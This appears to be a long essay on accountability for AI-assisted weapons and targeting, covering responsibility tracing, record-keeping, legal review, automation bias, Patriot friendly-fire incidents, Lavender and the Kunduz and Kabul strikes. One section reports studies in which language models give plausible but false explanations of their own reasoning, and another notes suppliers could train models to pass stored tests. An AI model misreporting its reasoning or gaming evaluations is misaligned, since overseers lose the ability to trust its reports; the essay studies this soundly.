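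The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. She does not have to be present at the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink. For the launcher classifier, somebody would have to know which objects it confuses with launchers, where the testers tried it and where the army plans to use it, but nobody would have to read the network's weights.

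Requiring one person to meet both halves of this condition makes it much stricter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The drilling truck case is very similar. The engineer knew about the three errors in 200, and the colonel knew that she would answer for the attack, but nobody had both kinds of understanding.

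The words "in a position to understand" are a weak point, because a general with an unread annex in his drawer is arguably in a position to understand it. An army might therefore try to satisfy the condition by sending everything to everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this by requiring people who deploy a system to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. Its designers must not make this check unduly difficult, as hiding three errors in a long annex does.

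A system can also satisfy both conditions and still do terrible things. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why a court can convict her.

### A record and a name at every stage

For the munition in the drilling case, an army could arrange the following records in advance.

| Stage | Record | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
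| Purchase | A contract that lists what the supplier must disclose and the army may inspect | The official who buys the weapon |
| Training data | An inventory of what the images show and where they came from | The supplier's chief engineer |
| Testing | Results for each type of object and terrain, including every failure | The head of a test unit independent of the supplier |
| Weapons review | A legal opinion with conditions of use | The reviewing lawyer and the official who accepts the opinion |
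| Mission limits | The area, duration, target type and maximum number of attacks | The commander |
| Operator training | The known failures that the instructor demonstrated | The instructor and the operator |
| Attack | A log of the software version, settings, objects considered and scores | The officer who secures the log |
| Review after the strike | A finding on the cause, and the corrections made | An investigator from outside the unit |

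The contract determines what anyone can inspect later. If the army has bought only the right to use the software, the supplier can refuse to show an investigator its training data. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers in late 2025 over intellectual property and who decides how the systems may be used. The most public of these disputes, with Anthropic, went to court. In late March 2026, a federal judge declared the Pentagon's punitive measures unlawful and temporarily blocked them.

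In January of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the strategy, argues that such terms shift responsibility for managing risk to the government. An investigator might welcome this, because it would be clear who had decided on a particular use. But to manage the risk, the government also needs to know what the supplier knows about the model's errors, and a lawful-use clause doesn't provide that information.

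An inventory of training data is useful even to people who know nothing about neural networks. If it listed 40,000 pictures of launchers and 12 of drilling rigs, all taken in the desert, a careful official would know what to test next. The January strategy may help a little, because it orders strict enforcement of rules that include shared data catalogues, as Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains. However, a catalogue that helps developers find data won't necessarily show which models were trained on it.

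Testers should also report how uncertain their results are. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three errors in 200 vehicles are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent. The best estimate of the chance of a wrongful attack over the 40 similar vehicles in the farming district was 45 per cent, but it could have been as low as 11 per cent or as high as 83.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and doesn't have to publish it. A lawyer can judge a poisoned dart unlawful from its design alone, but whether a classifier distinguishes well enough depends on where the army uses it. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) points out that reviewers can approve a weapon on condition that it is used only at certain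 times and in certain ways. The drilling case shows that a written instruction may not be enough. The munition's software could enforce the condition by rejecting any search area outside the approved desert, unless a named officer overrode it and recorded a reason.

Short conditions also make the commander's task more realistic, because a tired officer can follow an instruction such as "Do not use within ten kilometres of farmland". Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can obey the law in that setting, whether the enemy could tamper with it, whether staff could switch it off at once, and how well they are trained. Few generals could work through this list during a battle.

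Operators need to learn about the failures too. According to Kwik and Van Engers, one of the main reasons Patriot batteries attacked friendly aircraft in 2003 was that the designers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses. The crews therefore never learned of weaknesses they might have guarded against.

A log stored only on the munition would be destroyed with it, so the munition has to transmit the log before it strikes. If each object the munition considers produces a 100-kilobyte image and a few numbers, sending the record for 40 objects over a one-megabit-per-second link would take about 32 seconds. Sending the record for the chosen target alone would take less than one second, and the army could require the munition to send at least that much before it dives. Jamming might prevent this, and a transmission can reveal the weapon's position, so some attacks would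 leave no log beyond the settings the sergeant entered. The log should also cover navigation because, as Kwik and Van Engers note, functions that seem non-critical can determine what a weapon attacks.

Investigators who have the image and the exact version of the classifier can rerun the decision, then edit the mast out of the picture and see whether the label changes. They can't do this with a human witness. The test works best if the developers freeze the network before deployment. If it keeps learning in the field, somebody has to save its weights as they were at the moment of the attack.

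The final review should lead to corrections as well as blame. After the munition hit the crane truck, two days before the drillers died, an investigator with these records could have warned every unit that had the same software.

### Whether a fully opaque weapon would be lawful

Kwik and Van Engers argue that international humanitarian law already requires some of this. None of its rules mentions opaque models, but many assume that people can foresee what a weapon will do. Kwik and Van Engers follow this assumption through three periods.

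Before an army adopts a weapon, it has to make sure the weapon isn't indiscriminate, which means that soldiers can direct it at a military target and control its effects. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the M-87 Orkan rocket was indiscriminate as used against Zagreb, because nobody could aim it at specific targets there. If developers can't tell how a classifier will behave outside its training data, they can't assure an army that soldiers will be able to direct it and control its effects.

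Before an attack, a commander who can't predict what the system will do can't judge proportionality or take useful precautions. After an attack, the state has to suppress violations, which includes finding out what went wrong and preventing it from happening again. It also has to prosecute the gravest breaches. Both duties are difficult to meet if no one can explain why the system failed. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state using a fully opaque weapon could hardly meet all these obligations, so using one could breach international humanitarian law.

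The conclusion is sound for a weapon about which nobody knows anything except that it works, but few real weapons fit that description. Testers can learn a lot about a network by giving it inputs and observing its outputs, even if they cannot interpret its weights. Kwik and Van Engers suggest that commanders probably need to understand a system only at this level, and they acknowledge that the law has never demanded perfect accuracy. A known error rate of 1.5 per cent is a foreseeable risk, although it may be an unacceptable one. Their argument therefore gives armies a legal reason to test, document and investigate, but much weaker support for a duty to explain every decision a network makes.

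A duty to keep test results would also weaken the incentive, familiar from trading, to prefer a model whose errors nobody could foresee.

### What an explanation can and cannot show

The husky example shows explanation methods at their best. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and two colleagues deliberately trained the flawed classifier for their 2016 paper *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. Their method divides a photograph into patches, hides different combinations of them, and records how the classifier's score changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

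score ≈ *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z* is 1 if a patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so a large *w* marks a patch that influenced the score. Twenty-seven students who had studied machine learning saw the classifier's predictions, and ten of them trusted it. After they saw that the important patches were snow, only three did.

The formula only approximates the network's behaviour around one photograph, and other methods can be worse. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested programs meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, erasing everything it had learned, and some popular methods still produced nearly the same picture. Those pictures had outlined the object in the photograph, which looks convincing but doesn't explain why the network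 chose its label.

Language models create a newer version of the problem, because they can write a fluent justification for anything. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June it said it was building a network of AI agents to support targeting decisions, NDTV reports. An officer who asks such a system why it recommends a truck as a target may well receive a sensible paragraph about masts and wheelbases, even if those features played no part in the recommendation.

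Two studies that Anthropic published in 2025 give reasons to distrust a model's written explanation of its own decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculations inside another Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, in which you carry the one.

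These experiments tested general-purpose models on civilian tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to targeting. They do show that a model can give a reasonable but false explanation for a correct answer. An investigator should treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the supposed cause. If the system's explanation is that it recommended the truck because of the mast, but it still recommends the truck after the investigator removes the mast from the picture, the explanation was wrong.

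### Reliability and the auditors who measure it

Some philosophers would not require explanations at all. Alex John London argued this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium, but trials showed that both drugs helped. London thinks patients should prefer a diagnostic program with proven accuracy to one whose decisions can be explained. Civilians in a war zone might also care more about a weapon's proven accuracy than about whether its decisions can be explained.

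He is right that an accurate opaque system can be better than an inaccurate one that everybody understands. But rare errors require large tests. If a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below roughly

3 ÷ *n*

To show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 suitable vehicles in a row without a mistake. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. An enemy can change his camouflage in a week, so the result could soon stop being informative. Drug trials don't have this problem because the human body doesn't change to defeat the drug.

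Explanations can help here by suggesting what to investigate. Once the highlighted snow had raised suspicion, the obvious next step was to test the classifier on pictures of huskies in snow. It seems sensible to let tests decide whether a weapon enters service and to use explanations to choose the tests and investigate failures.

Dowding and Taylor would rely on auditors for such evaluation, and recommend a method that social scientists use to study discrimination. In an American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. Those with typically white names were 50 per cent more likely to lead to an interview. The researchers detected the bias without knowing how any employer made decisions. Auditors could similarly test a classifier without access to its weights, by showing it pairs of images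 that differ in one respect, such as whether a rig's mast is up or down.

But civilians under attack do not hire the auditors, and Dowding and Taylor observe that audits for harm to outsiders have depended on activists and on companies' need to comply with regulation. An army might pay for an audit of how many launchers a classifier finds, but never for one of how many drilling rigs it leads the army to attack. A legislature would have to require the second audit, guarantee the auditors access and protect their independence.

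### What trading firms have that armies lack

Most of the records in the table have a counterpart in finance, where regulators require limits, tests, written controls and tags that identify an algorithm. It also helps to record what people asked for. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, an American trader, of spoofing, and the appeals court that upheld the verdict relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs that would do this. An army should therefore keep the instructions and training objective it gave its supplier, as well as the finished software.

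Trading also leaves evidence that the firm doesn't control. Every trade has another party, and the exchange keeps its own record, so a firm would gain little by deleting its logs. A munition's log, by contrast, may exist only on the army's servers. Signatures are not a complete remedy either. Knight Capital's chief executive had signed the annual certificate, but that didn't prevent the router's failure.

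### Cost, speed and software that keeps changing

Kwik and Van Engers accept that a more interpretable weapon may cost more, take longer to develop and perform worse. Freezing a network stops it from adapting to the enemy, and removing random variation makes its behaviour easier for the enemy to predict.

The pressure for speed is strong. *Governance as a “Blocker”* reports that the January strategy treats testing, contracting and security approvals as obstacles, which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. Courtney (2026) calls the strategy an unambiguous mandate for adopting AI at wartime speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a later memo that aims to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons. Soldiers under daily drone attack may die waiting for approvals, and it could be reasonable to give them a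 weapon that has passed only half its tests. But urgency is a poor excuse for not recording which tests were skipped, who allowed it and why, since that takes only a few minutes.

The same reforms do make it easier for an inquiry to find a responsible official. The strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, gives each priority project a leader and requires monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth also ordered the department to create a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. If the tests had been waived, however, these officials might understand that they were responsible without understanding what they were responsible for, which would meet only half of the tracing condition.

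Software that changes after its review is a harder problem. The strategy calls for suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The requirement seems to concern general AI models more than munitions, but any frequently updated weapon has the same problem. If a review takes six months and a new version appears every two months, reviewers will always be approving software the supplier has already replaced.

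An update can also change which errors a system makes without changing its overall error rate, so that the new version recognises drilling rigs but attacks fire engines. Testers can catch some of these changes by automatically running every version on the same stored images, which may take hours instead of months. They would have to keep the images secret from the supplier, who could otherwise train the model to pass. These tests would still miss new kinds of error, so a large change ought to require a full review.

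### The human who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems, the nearest human often protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure that person had little control over.

A civilian accident shows that good records don't prevent this. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car recorded enough data for federal investigators to reconstruct its behaviour in detail. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not provided for people who cross outside a marked crossing.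 The investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was negligent, but so were people with much more power over the design.

An army could easily do the same to the sergeant. His name is on the search area and the two-hour limit, and a log that began at launch would contain no other decision. The longer chain of records gives him some protection, because it also contains the annex, the approval for desert use and the report on the crane truck. But this protection depends on holding signers responsible only for what they could actually decide. Before the army asks the sergeant to sign, it should tell him about the known failures and give him enough time to consider them and the authority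 to refuse the launch. If it can't, the colonel should sign instead.

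## Whether human review catches machine errors

Time and authority help the sergeant only if he notices when something is wrong. Three of the four positions on accountability assume that people in his place usually will notice. Only the fourth, strict liability, compensates the families whether or not anyone checked.

Human review can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It may lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it over one's own judgement.

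### What a careful check costs

Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets and 10 per cent of them are wrong. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If reviewers catch a share *d* of the 100 errors, the number of wrong targets they approve is

100 × (1 − *d*)

| | Quick review | Slow review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | 20 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Total time | About 5.6 hours | 500 hours |
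| Share of errors caught, *d* | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wrong targets approved | 90 | 20 |

One officer could finish the quick review in a day. The slow review would occupy 25 officers for two ten-hour days, or about seven hours of work for each additional error they caught. Armies buy this software largely to avoid such work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting tool called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces also relied on Maven in the 2026 strikes on Iran.

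Extra time does not guarantee a higher *d*. An officer who studies the same blurred picture for half an hour may still mistake a drilling rig for a missile launcher, because the mast that caused the classifier's error can mislead her too. She needs information that the software didn't use, such as a report that an aid agency is drilling wells nearby.

Careful reviewers will also reject some correct recommendations. If they rejected a tenth of the 900 correct ones, the army would lose 90 lawful targets, and their commander might complain about that long before anyone complained about the errors.

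### Friend or foe in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people respond to such advice by surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds, each time seeing a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and giving an answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

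The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers told participants that this adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. Telling them that the algorithm was well tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and making the round harder raised it by 3.5. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

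The curve shows how much people relied on the algorithm, which is not the same as automation bias. Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was often sensible. Participants also had little skill of their own, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. An officer who reviews targets for a living may do better.

Kahn and her colleagues therefore gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the algorithm was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice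 scores, background in AI and other differences. (The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are shares of all the rounds, including those with correct advice.) Cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

This is the best evidence so far that future officers do not simply do what a machine tells them, but it does not show that they would catch 92 per cent of its errors. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm would not have changed her answer, so the researchers would not have counted her as biased, even though the error would have gone through. Every participant also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A targeting officer may see the software's label first, which makes it harder to form an independent opinion. Armies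 could hide the label until the officer has made her own assessment, but they would then save less time than they had hoped.

The reason the cadets did better is uncertain. West Point teaches them about AI, but it also selects them, and they took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their statistical model gives the idea little support, since a participant's background in AI did not predict whether he or she followed wrong advice. However, they tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

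They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is hard to accept because the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so participants would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice. The count probably includes people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

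Language models may be harder to check than an algorithm that outputs only "friend" or "enemy", because they also give reasons for their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's advice. The researchers planted errors in half of the advice given to one group, which scored about 73 per cent, while the doctors who received sound advice scored 85 per cent.

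The trial was small and had nothing to do with war, but it gives reason not to rely on a training course. The cadets could check a wrong answer against the shape of a wing, whereas the doctors had to find the flaw in plausible reasoning. An officer who reads a paragraph on why a truck is a launcher is more like the doctors.

### Two aircraft that Patriot crews shot down

The best evidence on how people review a machine's decisions when they fear an incoming missile comes from the Patriot air-defence system, since no experiment reproduces that fear. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, and in semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

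The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the accident to many factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

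The crew did check the software's label by signalling the aircraft's transponder, a device that identifies friendly aircraft. They got no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery had no codes for a second type of identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had almost nothing to compare with the label. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

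After an earlier accident, commanders wanted an extra human check before each Patriot launch, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for more than 35 years. Units left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference produced what looked like the track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The extra check failed because the officer either did not know or did not remember what his order would do.

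US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the launch. With each group's report, the others became "increasingly confident", according to findings quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Three groups had reviewed the same target, but if interference had misled both radars, their agreement was no evidence that the missile existed.

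The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three general faults. The transponder system worked very badly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

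Those numbers help to explain why a crew could trust the system too much. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a tiny error rate, but crews had to decide only about the few objects that the software had classified as threats. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Someone who had heard that the software was almost never wrong would have badly underestimated the chance that a particular alarm was false. The same problem arises in any search for rare targets among many civilians.

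Training had made Patriot crews less able to notice the system's errors. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley had warned about such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. He argues that people cannot stay alert through long uneventful periods, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests.

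An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had given the ready order, because it thought he had enough information to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that nobody would be disciplined. The pilot's father, who had flown in combat himself, did not hold the operators responsible either.

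Engineers could read Patriot's criteria as easily as Knight Capital's code, so neither accident required an opaque model. A crew relying on a neural network would have the same minute to decide and would be less likely to know which kinds of aircraft the software tends to confuse with missiles.

### What is known about Lavender

Patriot crews had a minute because a missile seemed to be coming at them. Officers who choose targets from a list usually have more time, but according to one account of the war in Gaza, they used even less. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, an AI-based program. Progressive Hub's *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, which quotes the article, describes his sources as six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved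 in using AI to find targets.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* describes a program designed to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential targets for bombing. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) reports that the program scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched.

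The sources said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit got this figure by checking a random sample. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) nevertheless quotes one source who described the human reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. It also says that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence.

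If the account is accurate, what the officer checked mattered more than how long the check took. Asking whether the target is male will catch an error that involves a woman, but it cannot catch a man whom the program has wrongly marked as a militant, even if the officer spends an hour on it, so *d* would be zero for that kind of error.

The Israeli army rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). The army also said that its analysts must independently examine each target to verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own restrictions (Washington Times, 2024).

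The two accounts contradict each other on whether software identified suspected militants, but they disagree less about the human review. An order to examine every target does not show how thoroughly officers obeyed it, and a list of unconfirmed suspects would still be dangerous if officers confirmed them in seconds.

Much of the story remains unverified, as the article does not name its sources and Fortune could not confirm what they said. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his usual practice. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they attribute the use of Lavender's output to the confidence level commanders had decided to accept. If so, responsibility would shift from the reviewers to the commanders who set that level, but the targets would be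 no more accurate.

The 10 per cent error rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody outside the army knows how the unit chose its sample or what it counted as an error. If the rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly. Some of the people marked reportedly had only a loose connection to a militant group. The published claims also do not establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked because of Lavender, or whether officers checked more carefully later in the war.

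### People make mistakes without machines

Defenders of decision support can fairly point out that friendly fire also happens when people choose the targets. On 12 March 2001, a US Navy pilot at a training range in Kuwait mistook an observation post for his target and dropped three 500-pound bombs on it, killing five Americans and a New Zealander. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that investigators named pilot error as the main cause. On 23 March 2003, within a day of the Tornado's loss, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines in Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) lists poor communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting among the findings. Investigators decided that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

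People sometimes overrule a machine that is right. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the Aegis system aboard the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the plane down. More deference to the system would have saved everyone on the airliner.

Patriot also had successes. The Defense Science Board judged that it had intercepted eight of the nine Iraqi missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them harmed coalition forces. Even Hawley accepts that people who tried to approve every shot against a large salvo could be overwhelmed.

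Individual accidents cannot show which arrangement is safer, because investigators write reports about disasters and not about the many days when a pilot or a program got it right. Many accidents also can't be blamed clearly on either people or machines. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Seck writes in *Five minutes of chaos* that a Navy investigation blamed a rapid series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment.

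The better argument for decision support is that improving the software can reduce the total number of errors that get through, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers catch half of the 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, so 50 get through. The supplier then improves the software until it makes only 20 errors, but the reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of those, so 18 get through. This is realistic, since a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Human review has become nearly worthless in this example, yet fewer people die by mistake. An army in this position could defend its software but not the claim that a human checks every target. It would also be wrong to blame a reviewer for missing one of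 the 18 errors when her superiors had good reason to know that she would miss it.

Software with a lower error rate can still cause more deaths, because finding targets faster lets an army attack more of them. If human crews make 100 strikes and five are wrong, while a system with a 3 per cent error rate makes 300 strikes possible, wrongful strikes rise from five to nine. Defenders of the system might reply that the extra strikes shorten the war, but they would need separate evidence for that.

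### The data that would decide

An army could compare people and software using several thousand recorded cases whose true answers it has since established. It would assign the cases at random to officers working alone, to the software alone, and to officers with the software's advice. The officers should be as tired and hurried as they would be in war, and the cases should include civilian objects that resemble targets. The army would then count the wrong targets each arrangement approved and the real ones it missed. If officers with advice approved fewer wrong targets than officers alone, that would support using software to advise them. If they did no better than the software alone, the human review would be adding nothing.

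Such a test still takes place outside a war. To measure *d* in actual use, an army could insert recommendations it knows are wrong into its reviewers' daily work, and withdraw them before anyone could attack. Airports already test security staff this way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage. If reviewers caught ten of 50 planted errors, the estimate of *d* would be 0.2, and the true value would probably lie between 0.1 and 0.34, which is precise enough to rule out a claim that they catch most errors. The planted errors would have to resemble the software's real ones, since a reviewer who easily spots a hospital among the targets may still miss a drilling rig.

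Neither test would show whether total harm had fallen. To find out, investigators would need to examine a random sample of real strikes, including those nobody had complained about, and compare strikes that used the software with similar ones that did not. They would also need the total number of strikes before and after the army introduced the software, because if the error rate halved while the number of strikes tripled, the number of errors would rise by half.

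## Whether outsiders can establish who decided what

An army could run all of these tests and tell nobody the results. Legislators, judges, journalists and bereaved families see only what the army shows them. To hold anyone to account for a wrongful strike, they have to learn who made the decisions behind it and what each of them knew.

### A secret programme around an opaque model

The American law professor Ashley Deeks calls this the problem of the "double black box". *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book of the same name, describes the outer box as the secrecy that has always surrounded national security and the inner box as AI that people cannot understand. In a review of the book, Patel (2025) thinks it amply demonstrates that the two combine.

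Government secrecy and the opacity of the model each make the other harder for outsiders to overcome. A senator with a security clearance may read a classified test report but have nobody on her staff who can judge the tests, while a university researcher who could judge them has no clearance. And when officials tell Congress they don't know why a system recommended a target, outsiders can't tell whether the model really can't be explained or the officials are withholding an embarrassing explanation.

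In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Deeks considered borrowing from the American law on covert operations, which requires the president to approve each one in writing and notify Congress's intelligence committees. That would at least record who decided to start a risky programme. But the notified legislators could not discuss it in public, and approval of a programme does not show who approved a particular strike.

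### Two strikes that people decided on

Outsiders struggled to establish who made military decisions long before machine learning. Before dawn on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the aid organisation that ran the hospital, had sent its coordinates to American forces a few days earlier.

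US Central Command released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages the following April. The crew had meant to hit a building about 400 metres from the hospital that the Taliban had captured. They had taken off early, without the list of protected sites that included the hospital, and their data link then failed, so nobody could send them the list. The coordinates of the intended building pointed their sensors at an empty field, so they searched nearby for something that matched the building's description and found the hospital.

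Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary penalties. Nobody faced a criminal trial, because the investigators concluded that nobody had known the building was a hospital. The published version of their report left out most of the names.

The strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, followed a suicide bombing at the city's airport. American analysts watched a white Toyota for about eight hours and decided that its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another attack. He worked for an American aid organisation and was carrying containers of water. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first called the strike "righteous". Reporters from the New York Times then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews. The Pentagon admitted its mistake a week after they published their findings.

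The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, investigated and kept his report classified. He told the press he had found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law. In December the defense secretary decided not to punish anyone. The Times later had to sue to get video of the strike and part of the military's own investigation.

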